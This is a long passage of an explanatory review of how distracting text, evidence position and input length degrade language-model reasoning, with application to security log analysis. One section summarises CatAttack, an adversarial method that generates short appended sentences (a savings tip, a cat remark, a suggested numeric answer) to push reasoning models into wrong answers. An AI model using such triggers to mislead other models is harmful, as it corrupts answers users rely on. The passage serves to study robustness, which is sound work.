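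The document tests use hard negatives that came with the original datasets, and these can also contain answers. One question is who has won the Grammy for album of the year most often. According to the added text, Taylor Swift holds the record with four wins, but further down it lists a sound engineer with five. The passage therefore contains a false answer and apparently the true one.

The shop and airline tests may have a different problem. In the published example, the "question" is a brief for someone playing the customer, who "will not say anything that is not asked". The hard negative is written in the same style and concerns frequent-flyer offers and the customer's bank card. If the researchers added it to the customer's brief, some failures may come from a confused simulated customer rather than the model under test. This could affect the headline loss, which is based on the shop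 test's score of 0.8.

Some hard negatives are harmless, like a story about a theft in a department store that never identifies the thief. The losses in the last column of the table therefore mix distraction with reasonable responses to misleading text, in unknown proportions. Random documents and conversations are a better guide to the effect of irrelevant material. They reduced the four models' ordinary averages by between 7.5% and 25.4%.

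Even those figures need some caution, because they don't fit the researchers' description of the scoring. Unless a test had its own rule, a question counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts was right. Eight random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer about 90% of the time. Yet the small model scored only 30.0% on the clean four-option science test, and 17.3% when a random conversation was added. Either the researchers used fewer attempts on this test or the scoring failed to recognize many answers. If the scoring was at fault, some of the drop would come from badly formatted replies.

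### Similar text draws longer reasoning

Lee and colleagues also measured how closely each distractor resembled its question. They used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They then sorted the pairs of questions and distractors into five bands. From the least to the most similar band, accuracy fell and the number of reasoning tokens rose. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers. Models seem to spend the extra steps checking text that looks relevant, whatever its length.

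The five bands pool all three kinds of distractor, so the top band is presumably mostly hard negatives and the bottom one mostly random text. Part of the trend may therefore come from false evidence rather than similarity. Comparing more and less similar passages that are all known to be harmless would show whether it does.

Another experiment shows that length alone cannot explain the losses. The researchers mixed different kinds of distractor while keeping the total length constant. Mixtures did more harm than any single kind, and a mixture of all three did the most.

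Models also became less certain as the number of hard negatives went from zero to ten, as measured by a steady rise in entropy. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, and it is high when many tokens are about equally likely. The rise is mildly encouraging, because a system could use high entropy as a sign that an answer needs checking.

Lee and colleagues examined the attention weights of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, to see whether models focus on distractors. The questions were trivial, for example about a cat and a dog, with an added sentence giving the probability that the animals have certain weights. The model put much more attention on the added sentence when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits the idea that a distractor draws attention away from the question. But once a model starts calculating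 with a number from that sentence, it must attend to it, so the extra attention could also be a result of the mistake.

### Is long reasoning a cause or a symptom?

The cat-and-dog questions come from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, in which Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. Each question names two items, such as an apple and an orange, then gives one to five distractors, and ends by asking how many fruits there are, to which the answer is always 2. The distractors are either statements full of numbers or snippets of code.

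The researchers compared long and short reasoning in two ways. In the first, they had each model answer every question five times, ranked the five answers by length and calculated the accuracy at each rank. With five numerical distractors, DeepSeek R1's shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest 30%. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions. But the result does not show that length causes errors, because early confusion may also lead a model to write more.

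In the second, the researchers controlled the length of the reasoning by giving each model a token budget and prompts such as "think harder", or by switching reasoning off. With numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning and fell to between 85% and 90% with more. With code snippets, it fell to about 80%. DeepSeek R1 showed no comparable decline when the researchers set its budget.

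So extra reasoning probably causes some of Claude Opus 4's errors, while for DeepSeek R1 it may be mostly a symptom rather than a cause. Neither conclusion is certain. Telling a model to think harder could itself suggest that a simple question has a catch. The budgets also changed the actual length of the reasoning only modestly, so a real effect on R1 could have been too small to see.

The models' written reasoning also gives some support for a causal effect. Gema and colleagues describe models that start with the distractors, consider the simple answer, then return to the distractors and end up wrong. They would have been right if they had stopped at the simple answer. The models also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, much like the models that subtract the small kiwis when solving word problems.

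OpenAI's o3 did not follow this pattern. It was fairly stable with numerical distractors, perhaps partly because it reasoned more briefly than the other two models, and with code snippets it improved when given a larger reasoning budget. It was weaker on questions that resembled well-known problems. One question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models tried to solve the birthday paradox instead. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate here, apparently because they disguised the paradox.

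Longer reasoning did not cause this harm on GSM-IC, the test with sentences about shoe sizes and bus rides, or on three other sets of arithmetic problems. The counting questions may be unusually likely to show the harm because they are so easy that a model starts near 100% accuracy, which further reasoning can barely improve.

Results were mixed on a task closer to real data, in which models predicted 500 students' grades from details such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. When Claude Opus 4 had no examples, longer reasoning made it rely more on sleep and stress and predict less accurately. Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini and, to some extent, DeepSeek R1 also did worse with larger reasoning budgets. Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 showed no clear trend, and Qwen3-32B improved. When the prompt included 8 or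 16 students with their real grades, Claude Opus 4 again relied mainly on study time.

Lee and colleagues repeated the first comparison, which ranks five answers by length, on four of their harder tests. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on two of the tests and less accurate on the other two. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on all four. This suggests that the pattern extends beyond trivial counting. However, it is again unclear whether the extra length causes the errors, and the hard negatives may include false evidence.

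When someone searches logs with a model, a long chain of reasoning is thus a warning sign under either explanation. A smaller reasoning budget would help if the length causes the errors, but it would leave the confusion in place if the length is only a symptom.

### Do sleeping cats confuse a model?

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for short sentences that lead a reasoning model to wrong answers when added to any mathematics problem. In their method, CatAttack, one language model writes additions and tries them on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without long reasoning. The additions led DeepSeek V3 to wrong answers on 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of them did the same to DeepSeek R1. In a manual check, only 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning.

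The researchers picked three of the successful additions that could go with any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around some number, such as 175. The chance that at least one of the three would mislead R1 was 4.5%, compared with a normal error rate of 1.5%. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the figures were 8.0% and about 2.8%.

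The apparent tripling may be mostly the result of giving the model three attempts and counting an error in any of them. With a 1.5% chance of error on each attempt, a model would make at least one error 4.4% of the time even if the added sentences had no effect. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%. Unless the normal error rates also allow for three attempts, the combined figures are about what chance would produce.

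The results for single sentences are more informative, though an error rate of 1.5% on 225 problems is only three or four errors. The numerical hint doubled R1's error rate, and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7. The cat remark left it unchanged, assuming the paper numbers the sentences in the same order throughout. That result contradicts the paper's abstract, according to which the cat remark more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The cat remark is also the only clear distractor of the three, because the hint suggests a false answer and the advice is phrased as an instruction.

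CatAttack may affect answer length more than accuracy. When a sentence was added to the problem, 16.2% of R1's answers and 9.9% of o1's were more than twice as long as the originals. Some of this is ordinary variation, since a model's answers to an unchanged problem can also differ greatly in length.

### Tools help until the input is noisy

An investigator would more likely run a model as an agent, which calls tools over several steps and decides what to do after each result, than paste in a log and wait for an answer. Lee and colleagues gave their reasoning models tools such as a document search and a calculator. These agents did better than the same models without tools on questions without distractors, but worse when any of the three kinds of distractor was present.

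The researchers suggest that agents trust whatever a tool returns, and that a mistake in one step becomes a premise for the next. A confused agent may also keep searching and collect more irrelevant text. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment compares only final scores and does not test them separately. If they are right, the risk for log analysis is considerable. An agent that mistakes an administrator's login for the intruder's would follow the administrator in its next queries and retrieve more harmless activity that seems to belong to the attack.

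### The same model with and without reasoning training

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training a model to reason. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, although their distractors are in images. They added true but irrelevant details to 506 pictures that accompany questions, and people checked that the right answer stayed the same. They then compared reasoning models with ordinary models of the same architecture.

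Irrelevant detail reduced the accuracy of every reasoning model more than that of its ordinary counterpart. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6.3 points, while five reasoning models built on it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2 points and its reasoning version lost 4.0. Wrong answers often cited the added detail as evidence. When the researchers blurred or otherwise degraded the pictures instead, the reasoning models lost about as much accuracy as the ordinary ones.

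These are small models, and the five built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B come from different research groups, whose training may have weakened them in other ways. One of the five models was 8 points less accurate than the original on clean pictures. The Qwen3 pair is a better controlled comparison, but the extra loss is only about 14 questions.

Results from larger models suggest instead that reasoning helps. GPT-5, which reasons, lost 3.6 points, while the older GPT-4o lost 7.5. The two differ in much more than reasoning, so general progress could explain the smaller loss. Newer models have since superseded both of them, as well as o1-preview, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Claude Opus 4 and o3, so the losses may be different in current models. A useful test would give a current model the same questions and distractors at several reasoning budgets, after people had checked the distractors for false evidence.

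## Does it matter where in a long input the evidence stands?

Moving evidence within the input can change whether a model uses it. Researchers call this a position effect. Models from 2023 often did best when the evidence was at the very beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle. Later measurements differ on the size of the effect and even its direction.

### Lost in the middle

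In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the annotated answer. The others were the passages that a search program had picked as most relevant among those without that answer. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different places in the list. They counted a reply as correct if it contained a right answer.

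The table gives the models' accuracy in percent with 20 passages and, for comparison, with no passages and with only the passage that held the answer.

| Model | No passages | Answer in 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Only the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
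| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo fell 22 points when the passage containing the answer moved from first place to tenth, then rose 9 points when it moved to last place, so accuracy plotted against position forms a U. With the passage in the middle, accuracy was slightly lower than when the model was given no passages. A version of the model with a larger context window fell to 50.5% with 30 passages, 5.5 points below its accuracy with none.

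That comparison with memory became the paper's best-known result, but it holds for only one of the four models in the table. The other three always did better with the passages than without them. The prompt also included an instruction to use only the search results. A model that followed this instruction but overlooked the right passage would not answer from memory, so it could easily score lower than a model that had no passages and could answer from memory.

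For some models, adding passages lowered accuracy more than changing the position of the right one. Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only about 4 points between the best and worst positions, but it was 16 points lower with 20 passages than with the right passage alone, even when that passage was in the best position. For MPT-30B-Instruct, the differences were 4.5 points for position and 25.6 for the added passages.

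The U-shape remained when Liu and colleagues replaced the hard negatives with random Wikipedia passages, although all models then scored higher. It also remained when they shuffled the passages without the answer and told the model that the order was random. GPT-4, tested on 500 of the questions, was more accurate than the other models but showed the same pattern.

A second task tested little besides search. The model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. The version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with the larger context window fell to 45.6% when the wanted pair was in the worst position in a list of 300, an input of about 15,000 tokens. When the wanted identifier appeared before the list as well as after it, the same model scored 100%.

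This suggests that the model did poorly partly because it processed the whole list before reaching the question. But repeating the question hardly changed the results with Wikipedia passages, so this may help only when the evidence contains an exact copy of the search term.

### Why early and late tokens have an advantage

A language model learns to predict the next token, so it must not have access to later tokens during training. A rule called the causal mask therefore lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model applies attention in many successive steps, called layers. From the second layer on, the tokens it attends to already contain information from the tokens before them.

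Suppose an input has three tokens, and each spreads its attention equally over everything it can see. After one layer, the third token draws a third of its content from each of the three. After two layers, content from the first token can have reached the third by three routes:

- It moved to the third token in the first layer and stayed there.
- It moved to the second token in the first layer and to the third in the second.
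- It stayed in place in the first layer and moved to the third token in the second.

The second token has two routes and the third has one. After two layers, the three tokens' shares are 61%, 28% and 11%, and a third layer raises the first token's share to 79%.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. For the token at position j, the share is at most

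C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t,

where t counts the layers and C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The later a token stands, the faster this limit shrinks. The proof applies to a network that consists only of attention. Real models also carry each token's own content forward from layer to layer, which should weaken the effect.

Position encodings have the opposite effect. They adjust the attention score between two tokens according to how far apart the tokens are. One type subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance. Another, rotary encoding, rotates each token's vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends partly on their distance. Both types tend to favour nearby tokens, though rotary encoding does so much more gently.

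Wu and colleagues also work out what happens when a distance penalty of strength m meets the causal mask. Up to constant factors, the influence of a token that stands x places back is

(t + x choose x) · e^(−mx).

The first factor counts the ways to cover a distance of x tokens in t + 1 jumps, one for each layer. It grows with distance, because more routes lead back to a distant token. The second factor is the accumulated penalty. Their product is largest at a distance of

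x* = t / (e^m − 1).

With 30 layers (t = 30) and a penalty of m = 0.1, the most influential token is about 285 positions back. Doubling the penalty reduces that distance to about 135 positions, while adding layers increases it.

Under this formula, earlier tokens in a short input have more influence, and the first token has the most. In a long input, influence peaks part of the way back from the end and then declines toward the first token. Neither curve dips in the middle, so these two mechanisms alone do not explain the U-shaped results for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

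Wu and colleagues found that training data helps explain why models favour both ends of an input. They trained small attention networks to find which of eight labelled items matched a final item and give its label. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere during training, deeper networks favoured early items and showed no U-shaped pattern. When the match was always first or last, networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle. Networks with the causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the first item.

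Ordinary text plausibly has a similar slant, since documents often state their subject at the start and each word depends heavily on the few before it. Instructions to chatbots also tend to come at the beginning. Liu and colleagues tested whether training on such instructions caused the U-shape, and found it in MPT-30B both before and after that training. The rest of the training data could still be the cause, but nobody has shown by the same kind of experiment that it produces the effect in a large model.

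### Is the dip in the middle unavoidable?

A competing theory attributes the U-shape entirely to the architecture. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) calculates how strongly each input token can affect a network's output, and concludes that the U-shape is a "structural inevitability" of deep models with a causal mask. According to the paper, the dip in the middle exists before any training and deepens relative to the end of the input over the first 100 training steps.

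The two theories measure different things. Wu and colleagues follow attention through a simplified network and then test the accuracy of trained networks, while the 2026 paper calculates sensitivity, largely before training. Low sensitivity to a position before training does not mean that the finished model will fail there. The paper leaves open whether specialized training could close the gap, and proposes measurements on large public models as future work.

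Liu and colleagues' results for Meta's Llama-2 models cast doubt on the claim that the U shape is inevitable. The versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters showed the U, but the 7-billion version did better only when the evidence was near the end of the input, even though it is also a deep model with a causal mask. Size, training or both must therefore affect the shape.

Training can also reduce the effect. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the effect to training that never teaches a model that crucial information can appear anywhere in its input. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on questions whose answers depended on segments of about 128 tokens, placed within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. They report that this largely overcame the loss in the middle. This doesn't show that training data caused the problem, because training might compensate for a bias that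 comes from the architecture. For an investigator, the cause matters less than whether this training helps with logs.

Other explanations focus on the first few tokens. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reviews several of them, including "attention sinks", initial tokens that absorb surplus attention even when they mean nothing. Since attention weights must sum to one, a model with nothing useful to attend to must still put the weight somewhere. Wu and colleagues attribute these sinks to the causal mask, because the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. The explanations overlap a good deal, and several could be true at once.

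### Finding an exact phrase is too easy

A popular test of how models handle long inputs hides one sentence, the needle, in a large amount of unrelated text, the haystack. The question usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the needle by matching words, without understanding either sentence.

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) removed this shortcut by using questions and needles with almost no words in common. One needle says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To find this needle, the model must connect the opera house to Dresden, the city it is in.

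GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short versions of the test, 98.1% at 1,000 tokens and 69.7% at 32,000, which is only about a quarter of its context window. OpenAI's later GPT-4.1 scored 64.7% at 128,000 tokens. Restoring shared wording between the question and the needle made the task much easier.

How well small models handle long inputs depends on the type of question. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.4% on a set of ordinary document questions at 4,000 tokens and 77.0% at 32,000. On the NoLiMa test, its score fell from 36.7% to 17.2%. Qwen3-4B fell from 85.2% to 75.4% on the ordinary questions and from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa. A good score on long inputs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how closely the questions matched the evidence.

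In the same paper, changing the rotary position encoding according to the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5%. So the way a model handles position accounts for some of its difficulty with these questions. But at 32,000 tokens, even the altered model scored only 29.1%.

NoLiMa (Modarressi et al.) found that models did worse on the simpler questions when the evidence was in the middle of the input. For questions that needed an additional step of inference, the length of the input mattered more than the position of the evidence. The results therefore only partly support the lost-in-the-middle effect, though researchers often cite them as an example of it. A model that fails at 32,000 tokens may fail wherever the evidence is, and moving the evidence would then help little.

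Security logs contain both evidence that a model can recognize by name and evidence that it must infer from a program's behavior. In *From Alerts to Intelligence*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe SHIELD, a system that uses language models to investigate logs from individual machines. Before building it, they showed logs to several models. Every model noticed a program called WinBrute.exe, a known tool for stealing passwords. The models struggled with another attack, in which the intruder had renamed a tool called drakon to /tmp/vUgefal. To recognize the tool, a model would have had to infer its purpose from what it did.

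The two cases come from different datasets, and the logs of the second attack were missing some process names and commands, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the contrast fits the NoLiMa results, and it suggests that a test that plants the name of a well-known hacking tool in a log will overestimate how well a model can investigate.

### Newer models don't all favour the same places

*HELMET* (2024) repeated the position experiment with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, placing the evidence at six evenly spaced depths. Most models did best with evidence near the end, though some, such as Llama-3, still tended to do better with it near the beginning. In long inputs, models often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start, which contradicts the U-shape. One would expect this if, over such distances, the preference for nearby tokens outweighs the extra routes from early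 ones.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found much larger effects, which depended on the surrounding text. In inputs of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, with filler made up of questions without solutions, five models were 22 to 94 points less accurate when the target was in the middle than when it was at the end. At 8,000 tokens, the gap was 14 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 76 for Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash.

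The researchers then tested four newer releases. With filler that included solutions, three of the four were within 6 points of their end-position accuracy at 64,000 tokens. With the unanswered questions as filler, accuracy still dropped in all four. A model surrounded by unanswered questions may be unsure which one to answer, and the last one is the obvious choice. If so, these drops are partly due to confusion about the task rather than an inability to find something. That would still be a practical weakness, but a less serious one for an investigator whose question is always in the same place.

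When pieces of evidence conflict, models seem to give more weight to the earlier ones. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) examined how much each piece contributed to the answers of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and found that earlier evidence consistently contributed more in all seven, regardless of their size. This finding comes from a single dataset. It is compatible with the results in *HELMET*, because finding a fact and giving it weight are different tasks. A model could retrieve the latest log entries most reliably and still base its conclusion mainly on the first plausible account of an incident.

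Most of these tests have one target, whereas an intrusion usually leaves several traces that make sense only together. Two tests cited in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) are closer to that problem. OpenAI's MRCR places several nearly identical requests in a long conversation, and the model must return the reply to a particular one. GraphWalks fills the input with the connections of a graph, which the model must follow. If scores on such tests fall as the input gets longer, the cause could be the positions of the items, the number of similar items or the length itself.

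These position tests are good evidence that the effect still existed in the first half of 2026, at least with unfavourable filler. The models tested already have successors, so the results don't show how large the effect is in the strongest models now.

### Does position matter in real search results?

Many systems search an archive first and put only the highest-ranked passages into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If models use text better in certain positions in the prompt, it seems sensible to put the best passages there.

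Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* that this brings almost no benefit. They first ran a controlled test with one relevant passage and four others that were easy to dismiss. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy followed a shallow U, at 80.8% when the relevant passage came first, 79.0% when it came second and 82.7% when it came fifth.

They then measured how position changes the harm that a distracting passage does. Their measure is the probability that a model will answer from a passage that doesn't contain the answer, instead of declining to answer:

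distracting effect = 1 − p(no response).

A passage with a value above 0.8 counted as a hard distractor. Hard distractors had the most effect in the positions where relevant passages helped most. Their effect, measured across the full set of passages, was 36 to 44% at the beginning or end and 28 to 34% in between. A single hard distractor lowered the model's accuracy by about 6 points when it was third of five passages and by about 7 when it was last. Both losses are larger than the 3.7-point gap between the best and worst positions for the relevant passage.

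In real search results, good search programs rank both relevant passages and convincing irrelevant ones highly. For more than 60% of questions, the top ten results from programs that search by meaning included at least one hard distractor. Putting the top-ranked passages in the favoured places therefore helps the distractors as well as the evidence.

The researchers compared five ways of ordering the top five passages, including random order. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.0% with random order and 71.7% with the order designed to favour relevant passages. Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.6% and 74.3% respectively. None of the other four orders differed significantly from random order for any of the four models tested.

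These results are convincing for short lists of search results. They are weaker support for the explanation that the two effects cancel out, because position made little difference in the controlled test. An effect of less than 4 points would be hard to exploit even without an opposing effect. The experiments used at most ten passages, simple factual questions and models with no more than 70 billion parameters, so we can conclude little from them about inputs of 100,000 tokens, where other researchers have found larger effects.

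Individual answers can also change when the average score does not. If reordering the passages corrects 50 answers and makes 50 others wrong, the average is the same, but someone asking about one particular incident may get a different answer.

The cancellation may not carry over to logs that a model reads in chronological order. A search program tends to put evidence and similar-looking material next to each other near the top of a list. In a log, the intruder's login may be in the middle of the input while an administrator's similar login is at the end. Investigators can't move the intruder's line to a better position beforehand because they don't yet know which line it is.

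When a log is split into chunks, where the cuts fall determines whether a line is at the edge of an input or in the middle. Sun and colleagues estimate that one set of logs from the DARPA data contains 32.76 million tokens, so the logs would need at least 32 cuts even for a model with a context window of a million tokens. Moving the cuts and running the model again would show whether its findings depend on position.

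## Why can a longer input hurt even when the evidence has been found?

A model can copy out all the evidence it needs from a long input, word for word, and still get a problem wrong that it solves without the filler. Du and colleagues, who kept a model from working out x3 by adding 25,000 spaces, showed this in a series of experiments. For an investigator, this would mean that a model can quote the right log line and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

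### Copying the evidence and still failing

Du and colleagues tested two small models with public weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three proprietary ones: GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 and a version of Claude Sonnet. Three of the four tasks came from existing test sets: GSM8K for arithmetic, HumanEval for programming, and MMLU for multiple-choice questions on many subjects. In the fourth, the input lists the values of 50 variables, and the model must add up three of them.

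In the main experiment, each input began with the evidence and ended with the question, separated by up to 30,000 tokens of essays by the investor Paul Graham. The evidence should be easy to find because it is in one piece at the beginning. For GSM8K, it also includes worked steps towards the solution.

To check that Llama and Mistral could find the evidence, the researchers asked them to copy out the evidence and the question, and accepted only exact copies. Llama copied the text correctly for 97% of the MMLU questions, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it, yet its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. The gap between copying and answering was largest for Mistral on the sums. With 30,000 tokens of essays, it copied the text correctly 99% of the time but gave the right sum only 2% of the time, down from 68%.

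The paper's abstract gives the losses as 13.9% to 85%. The 85 is Llama's loss in percentage points on the sums, where its accuracy fell from 96% to 11%. Its exact copies also fell in that case, from 100% to 83%, but even if every failed copy led to a wrong answer, that would explain only 17 of the 85 points. The 13.9 seems to be Mistral's loss on MMLU with 7,500 tokens of essays, and some losses were smaller. The abstract also describes the inputs as well within the models' supported lengths. That is true of Llama, which supports 128,000 tokens, but 30,000 tokens is close to Mistral's limit of 32,000.

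A more serious doubt is whether a model that can copy the evidence also found it while solving the problem. The researchers ran the two tests separately. Copying a list only requires going from each entry to the next, whereas the sum requires picking out three entries from 50 similar ones. Some of the loss on the sums may therefore come from failing to find the right entries, which the copying test wouldn't reveal. This matters less for MMLU, where the evidence is a single problem description.

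### Blanks, masks and distance

Du and colleagues then varied the filler to narrow down the cause. The table shows the drop in score, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler. In the last column, a mask prevents the model from attending to the filler. The scores without filler come from the experiment with essays, and they differed slightly in the other experiments.

| Model and task | Score without filler | Essays in between | Blanks in between | Blanks before the evidence | Masked filler in between |
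|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96.0% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral, sums | 68.0% | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
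| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

Replacing the essays with blanks, which have no content that could mislead a model, reduced every loss but eliminated none. The meaning of the essays therefore explains only part of the harm.

Putting the blanks first places the evidence next to the question, at the end of the input. The losses that remain therefore can't be explained by the evidence being too far from the question or being overlooked in the middle of the input. Distance did matter for Llama on the sums, where the loss fell from 48 points to 20, but it made almost no difference on MMLU.

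Masked filler gets no attention weight, so it cannot draw attention away from the evidence. The model attends to the same evidence and question as in the short version, but they are further apart. Accuracy still fell by 8 to 50 points. Du and colleagues link the drop to training, which makes a model more used to some positions than others.

They conclude that the "sheer length" of the input does harm by itself. It seems more accurate to name at least two causes, the distance between the evidence and the question and the competition for attention from the filler, because no experiment removed both. The blanks still competed for attention when the evidence was next to the question, and the distance remained when the filler was masked. A further test could put masked filler before the evidence. Llama and Mistral use rotary encodings, which depend on the distance between tokens, so their calculations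 would be nearly the same as for the short input and accuracy should hardly fall.

Llama lost 50 points on HumanEval with masked filler but only 31.7 with blanks, even though masking should be milder. A text with an empty gap of 30,000 positions is unlike anything in a model's training data, so the mask itself may lower the score. The researchers also ran each experiment only once. Mistral's GSM8K score without any filler varied between 64.2% and 70.6% across the experiments, so differences of a few points in the table mean little.

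The proprietary models lost much less when blanks separated the evidence from the question. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum right even with 30,000 blanks. On GSM8K, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points and Gemini gained 6.2. Claude's score on MMLU fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its replies probably contained no readable answer. Claude's results for the sums and for HumanEval are identical to the decimal, which suggests a copying error in the paper. The researchers did not check whether these three models could find the evidence, because the models sometimes refused to copy it out. The claim that longer inputs hurt even when a model finds the evidence therefore rests on two small models that were already old when the paper appeared.

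### Eighteen models and a commercial interest

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tests more and larger models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports that all 18 became less reliable as the input grew. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits if people believe long inputs work badly. Hong wrote the report with two Chroma co-founders, Troynikov and Huber. Huber is also the company's chief executive. They published their code, which makes the results easier to check.

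In the most realistic test, models answered 306 questions about earlier conversations. They received either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, and a gap remained when models reasoned before answering. But this comparison doesn't show whether models failed to find the evidence or failed to use it. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that two dates were missing from the history when both were there.

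In another test, which required no search, models had to copy a text consisting of one repeated word, such as "apple", with a single "apples" somewhere in it. Every model became less accurate as the text grew, up to 10,000 words. While copying "orange", Gemini 2.5 Pro began writing what looks like a web address about sheriff's deputies in Orange County. In this test the output grows with the input, so the errors may come from writing a long text rather than from reading one. Hong and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism behind any of these losses.

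### How the weight on the evidence shrinks

The best understood candidate is attention dilution. A formula called softmax turns attention scores into weights. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each token's score and divides the result by the total for all tokens. Suppose that one token holds the evidence and scores m points higher than N other tokens, which all have the same score. The evidence then gets the weight

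w = e^m / (e^m + N).

With a margin of m = 10, e^m is about 22,000. The evidence has most of the weight as long as there are far fewer than 22,000 other tokens, and little of it when there are far more. To find the margin that keeps the weight at w, we can solve for m:

m = ln N + ln(w / (1 − w)).

| Other tokens (N) | Weight on the evidence if m = 10 | Margin needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
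| 1,000 | 0.96 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 16.0 |

The required margin grows with the logarithm of N, so every tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 points. This growth is slow, but a model whose margin stays the same still falls behind as the input gets longer. A single log chunk in the benchmark by Anand and colleagues is at least as long as the input in the table's second row.

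In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that dilution must eventually happen in any model that applies softmax to the whole input and has a finite vocabulary. A finite vocabulary keeps the scores within fixed limits, which caps the margin. If δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, no token can have a weight above e^δ / N when N tokens compete. The proof doesn't establish the length at which this becomes a problem, because that depends on δ.

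Veličković and colleagues also measured the gap δ in two small Google models as they processed a computer program of about 4,000 tokens. Each layer of a model runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads. The gap averaged 5.7 across Gemma 2B's heads and 5.8 across Gemma 7B's. A gap of 5.8 limits any single token in a 4,000-token input to about 8% of the weight. But the widest gap in Gemma 7B was 32.7, enough to prevent dilution at any practical length. An average head would therefore fall well short of a margin of 10 on this text, though the head with the widest gap could far exceed it. The program contained no particular fact to find, and gaps may be wider when a model is searching for one.

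To test the effect on accuracy, the researchers trained a tiny network with one attention head to identify a property of the largest item in a set, using training sets of at most 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, and its attention spread out as the sets grew. Dilution is probably not the only reason accuracy fell, because larger sets also contain more items nearly as large as the largest. The largest sets were also about a thousand times the size of the largest training sets, whereas Du and colleagues found losses at lengths the models officially support.

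### One wrong entry in a bank's log

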